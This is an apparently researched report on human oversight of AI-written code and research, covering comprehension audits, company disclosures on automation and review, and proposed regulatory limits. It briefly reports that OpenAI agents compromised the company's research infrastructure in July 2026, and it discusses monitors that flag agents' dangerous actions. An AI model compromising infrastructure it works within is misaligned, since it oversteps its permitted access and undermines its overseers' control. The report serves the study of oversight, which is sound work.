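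A company could run an elusion test on AI-written code by having engineers read a random sample of the changes that its AI reviewer approved and no person examined. This would take much longer than the legal version. A lawyer who can judge an email in a minute would finish 2,400 emails in 40 hours, but an engineer who spends an hour on each change would need more than a year of full-time work to read 2,400 changes.

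### Auditing what people understand

Spot checks can also test the people responsible for the work, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies. An audit might cover a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and the work may consist of hundreds of code changes.

Auditors would select work because it is important or new, because warning signs suggest that nobody examined it closely, or at random. They would study it for some time without telling the contributors. They could then decide that a meeting was unnecessary and explain why in a written report, but they would have to go ahead with any audit of randomly selected work. The company would choose who attends the meeting, and the auditors could also require others who played a significant role to attend.

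The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes. Contributors could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would also have to say if they had learned something only after finishing the work. The depth of understanding they need depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| **Thorough** | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
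| **Good familiarity** | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| **Limited** | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

One person doesn't have to know everything, but somebody present has to be able to answer on each important point.

A fictional example in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any test that stops early. The auditor asks to see where this happens. A colleague finds in the code that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median from completed tests, so a version whose test stopped early could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change and the automated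 tests had passed.

In the paper's other example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and gives a poor reason for ignoring the first run. The engineer admits this when questioned and passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous. A comprehension audit measures whether people know what they did, so a team can pass even if its work is wrong.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the contributors stop developing that work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until the contributors can show that they understand the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, and the company is not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result.

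### Warning signs

Bodkin and colleagues suggest five kinds of measure to help auditors decide where to look. Most rely on records of employees' conversations with AI agents.

- **Specification:** how concretely people state what they want, and whether they keep that description up to date.
- **Interaction depth:** how much they question, investigate and change what the agent does.
- **Inspection:** how often and for how long they examine its output.
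- **Documentation:** how complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them.
- **Review:** how often people review AI-written code, how quickly, and how much they comment.

So far, only the review measures have data, which come from the open-source projects discussed earlier. Falling figures would give auditors a reason to look more closely, but neither falling nor steady figures would prove how well people understand the work. The paper suggests comparing the measures with audit results to find out which measures predict a lack of understanding.

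### Would the audits work?

Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, because that gives a 90% chance of including at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in all. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The pilot would have no power to stop any work. Its targets include 90% agreement between auditors who grade the same audit separately.

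Even 22 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%, assuming that the auditors recognise every failure. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't show whether a company's staff understand their work or the audit doesn't detect ignorance. The organisers could test this by including a few people who had studied a project's documents for a day but never worked on it. If these people passed, the audit would be too easy.

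Contributors might also cram before the meeting. To counter this, the paper proposes giving short notice, asking follow-up questions and looking for records from the time of the work. These precautions would probably expose a team that had memorised a summary. A team that really learned its own code in three days would be harder to catch, and its result would make the company's unaudited work look better understood than it is. However, the possibility of an audit might persuade people to keep up with their work all year. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation.

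The auditors' independence is a more serious problem. A company's own auditors may face pressure to approve a release on time, while outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues recommend outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose, with a board to oversee them. They concede that few such auditors exist today and that most work with AI companies on a voluntary basis, which leaves their independence in doubt.

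The labour required seems a weaker objection for the largest AI companies. The pilot took about 45 auditor hours per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of the work would take about 4,000 hours, or two people working for a year. But few experts could do the job, and according to the paper, the method may be hard to extend to smaller organisations.

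## What do AI companies disclose, and could a coverage figure be used to set limits?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research and programming AI now does. Most of these figures measure automation and provide little information about checking. A regulator who wanted to limit unverified AI work would probably still start with them, because the companies already collect them.

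### What the companies publish

In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By August it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. By the definition Bodkin and colleagues quote, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic based the 26% on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation.

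OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks and how often people step in. In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published in October.

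The last column of the table shows what each measure helps establish: whether experts could verify the work, whether they reviewed it, whether the reviewer judged correctly, or none of these.

| Company | Measure | Date | Value | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Merged code that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Over 80% | None (automation) |
| **Anthropic** | Research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% | None (automation) |
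| **Anthropic** | How often staff correct or take over from Claude | Year to spring 2026 | Falling steadily | Did review, indirectly |
| **Anthropic** | Agent transcripts flagged each week, and passed on to people | September 2026 | About 100,000, and about 50 | Did review, for suspicious behaviour |
| **Anthropic** | Bugs behind past incidents that an AI reviewer would have caught | 2026 | About a third | Judged correctly, for an AI reviewer |
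| **OpenAI** | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which people intervened | Six months to summer 2026 | Over half | Did review, indirectly |
| **OpenAI** | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | October 2026 | 46% | None (automation) |
| **OpenAI** | Agent working time per researcher per day | October 2026 | 5.7 eight-hour days | None (automation) |
| **Google DeepMind** | Code changes that people had to steer or contribute to | October 2026 | About 88% | None (automation) |

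The share of code that AI writes is the least useful of these for judging oversight, because it would be the same whether people read all of that code or none of it. It also isn't a very good measure of automation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

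Intervention rates look more promising, but they can fall either because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 30 of 100 sessions, and engineers correct 20 of them when they read its work carefully but only 5 when they glance at it. If the engineers switch from reading to glancing, the intervention rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the number of faulty results they accept rises from 10 to 25. Anthropic's success rate has a similar weakness. A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so a session with a fault that both the user and the model miss counts as a success. On this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

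OpenAI's September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine. If the classifier judged 700 of 1,000 tasks and found 350 successes, the company would report 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The other 300 tasks would be more useful than the success rate for studying verification because they roughly indicate how much work is hard to judge, though an expert could probably judge some of them.

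The November average also covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. The Rundown AI notes that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise since March may come from better choices of task. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", but a fault rate can't be calculated from these complaints.

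OpenAI's figure for agent working time at least indicates how little time people would have to review each hour of that work. Agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent half of each working day on review would have about five minutes for every hour of agent work. However, much of that work may produce nothing that needs checking, and the company could add automatic checks.

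Of the figures AI companies disclose, Anthropic's monitoring figures come closest to showing what share of AI work people review. Its systems flag 100,000 transcripts each week, and people examine about one in 2,000 of them. Reading them all at an hour each would take 2,500 people working full time. But the monitors look for dangerous actions by agents, so the figure doesn't show how much ordinary work people have checked for mistakes.

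The only detection rate in the table is for an AI reviewer. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. These bugs had already got past whatever checks the company used at the time, so the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate with this estimate.

### Asking the staff

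Companies also survey their employees. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also used a staff survey as part of its evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of finer-grained answers, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one person who didn't answer a question as a "no".

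One answer can matter a lot in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether its AI could replace a junior researcher, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the company reports that all 20 said no, readers won't know that one person might have disagreed. Even if 20 randomly chosen engineers had all said no, up to about 14% of all the company's engineers could plausibly disagree.

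METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A survey can therefore be weak evidence for a conclusion that is right, and nobody would notice the weakness until the conclusion changed.

Asking engineers whether they can verify an AI's work would be even less reliable, because they may not know what they miss. A test with planted faults would take longer than a survey, but it would measure what engineers can find.

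Outsiders can rarely check these claims. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor its metrics.

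### The case for a limit

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company could then slow its agents to the speed of review or let them work faster than people can check, and competition favours the faster option. A limit accepted in advance would settle that choice before the pressure arose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger a limit.

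Suppose the payments company has 100 hours a month for review, each change takes an hour to check, and a rule requires the company to be able to verify at least 80% of its changes. Its agents could then deliver at most 125 changes a month. If better tools let engineers reach the same detection rate in 20 minutes per change, the maximum would rise to 375 changes a month. The rule gives the company a reason to invest in checking, which a fixed cap on output would not.

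OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop some of its work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing use for the affected training of Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A limit that covered only one model or project would probably shift unverified work elsewhere in the company.

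Companies and outside reviewers can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a limit on unverified work leaves this much room for interpretation, someone other than the company has to decide when the limit applies.

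### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues (2026) would set the minimum for people's understanding instead of for outputs. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, this "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. Organisations would periodically test people without AI help and take corrective action if their understanding had fallen below the threshold. These tests would reveal a loss of skill that AI-assisted reviews can hide.

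The proposal doesn't specify how an AI company should apply it, and comprehension audits are meant to fill that gap. Understanding also may not have a natural threshold. If engineers gradually catch fewer faults as their understanding of a program declines, any minimum level of understanding is partly a matter of choice, like a speed limit. A regulator can still choose one, but should base it on how many faults people miss at each level, which nobody has measured for AI research.

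Regulators already require proof of competence in other fields, and Bodkin and colleagues cite the rules for nuclear operators and drug manufacturers. They add that the underlying principles in those fields are well understood, whereas even the developers of advanced AI models can't fully explain the models' behaviour.

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for human oversight in words rather than as a number. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (quoted in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, 2024). Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override the output or stop the system.

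The Article doesn't specify a detection rate or the proportion of outputs people should check. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would rarely cover code that agents write inside an AI company, because ordinary programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

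A person with the power to stop a system may still be unable to judge it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who approve an agent's actions have to assess each decision as an expert would and anticipate unintended results. They also have to remember the agent's goals, plan and past actions, and current interfaces are not designed to help with this.

### How a company could raise its figure without checking more

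If a low figure means slower development, a company has a strong reason to raise it in the easiest way available. Suppose engineers can check 500 of 1,000 changes. If the agents also produce 1,000 one-line formatting changes that take seconds to check, the share rises from 50% to 75%. The company could also count junior engineers as qualified to approve code they have never worked on. One of 25 researchers in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues made a more general objection to limits on automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

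Two other methods can improve the reported figure while making the work less safe. Suppose the payments company produces 900 small changes a month, 20 of them faulty, and 100 large ones, 10 of them faulty. Engineers carefully review all the large changes and half of the small ones, and catch 70% of the faults in what they review. The company reports that people reviewed 55% of its changes.

A regulator then requires a share of at least 95%. The company reclassifies its 40 hardest large changes as "experiments", which it still releases but neither counts nor reviews. Six of the 10 faulty large changes are among these 40. Engineers now spend five minutes on each of the other 960 changes and catch 25% of the faults.

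| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes counted** | 1,000 | 960 |
| **Changes recorded as reviewed** | 550 | 960 |
| **Reported share** | 55% | 100% |
| **Faulty changes caught** | 14 | 6 |
| **Faulty small changes released** | 13 | 15 |
| **Faulty large changes released** | 3 | 9 |

The company now releases 24 faulty changes a month instead of 16, and three times as many large ones, while fully complying with the rule. A rule based on the verifiable share would have prevented some of this, because engineers who catch only 25% of faults in five minutes would not meet a reasonable detection standard, but it would not have stopped the company from leaving out the hardest changes.

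Someone who cares only about harm might prefer to limit the number of serious faults that reach customers, regardless of who reviewed what. A company that reviews 30% of its changes and releases 2 serious faults per 1,000 changes is safer than one that reviews 95% and releases 20, if the faults are equally harmful. The argument is strong for faults that are common and show up quickly. But companies count only the faults they find, so a company that looked less carefully could report fewer. A good record also can't rule out a rare disaster, so when work could cause one, a regulator has more reason to require a review by someone who has shown that they can find the relevant faults.

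### A minimal reporting form

A company could make its verifiable share much harder to manipulate by publishing the choices behind it. The example below uses the payments company's month from earlier, with 200 hours for review and a standard of 90% detection and 10% false alarms. The test results are invented.

| | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | What counts as one output, and how many there were | One completed request, however many pieces the agent delivers; 900 small, 100 large |
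| **Weighting** | The share by count, by labour and by possible harm | 91%, 23% and 23% |
| **Reviewers** | Who counts as qualified, and whether that has changed | Engineers whom the team already trusts to approve changes to this program; no change |
| **Budget** | Total hours, and time per output | 200 hours; 10 minutes for a small change, 8 hours for a large one |
| **Detection rate** | Results of a blind test for each kind of work, with false alarms | Large changes: 45 of 50 planted faults caught, 5 of 50 sound changes rejected |
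| **Assistance** | Tools used, and the result without them | One named AI reviewer; without it, 35 of 50 faults caught in large changes |
| **Uncertainty** | A range for each test result | True detection rate for large changes probably between 78% and 97% |
| **Exclusions** | Everything left out, and why | 40 experimental changes, released without review |

The assistance line matters because, without the AI reviewer, engineers fall short of the 90% standard on large changes. Only small changes then count, and if engineers still meet the standard on those, the share by possible harm falls from 23% to 8%. The uncertainty line matters too, because a true detection rate of 78% would also lower the share to 8%.

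Reporting the number of completed requests makes it harder for a company to improve its coverage figure by splitting up work, though it could still do so by giving its agents a larger number of trivial tasks. The shares by labour and harm would reveal most of this padding. The regulator would have seen from the exclusions line that the 40 hardest changes were missing from the count.

The form still depends on honest tests, and a company could plant obvious faults or choose its best engineers as reviewers. An outside organisation should therefore choose both the faults and the reviewers. It should also examine a random sample of everything the company released, including the exclusions, and publish the fault rate next to the form. Examining 300 changes a year at an hour each would take one person about two months, but many of the large changes would need a full day.
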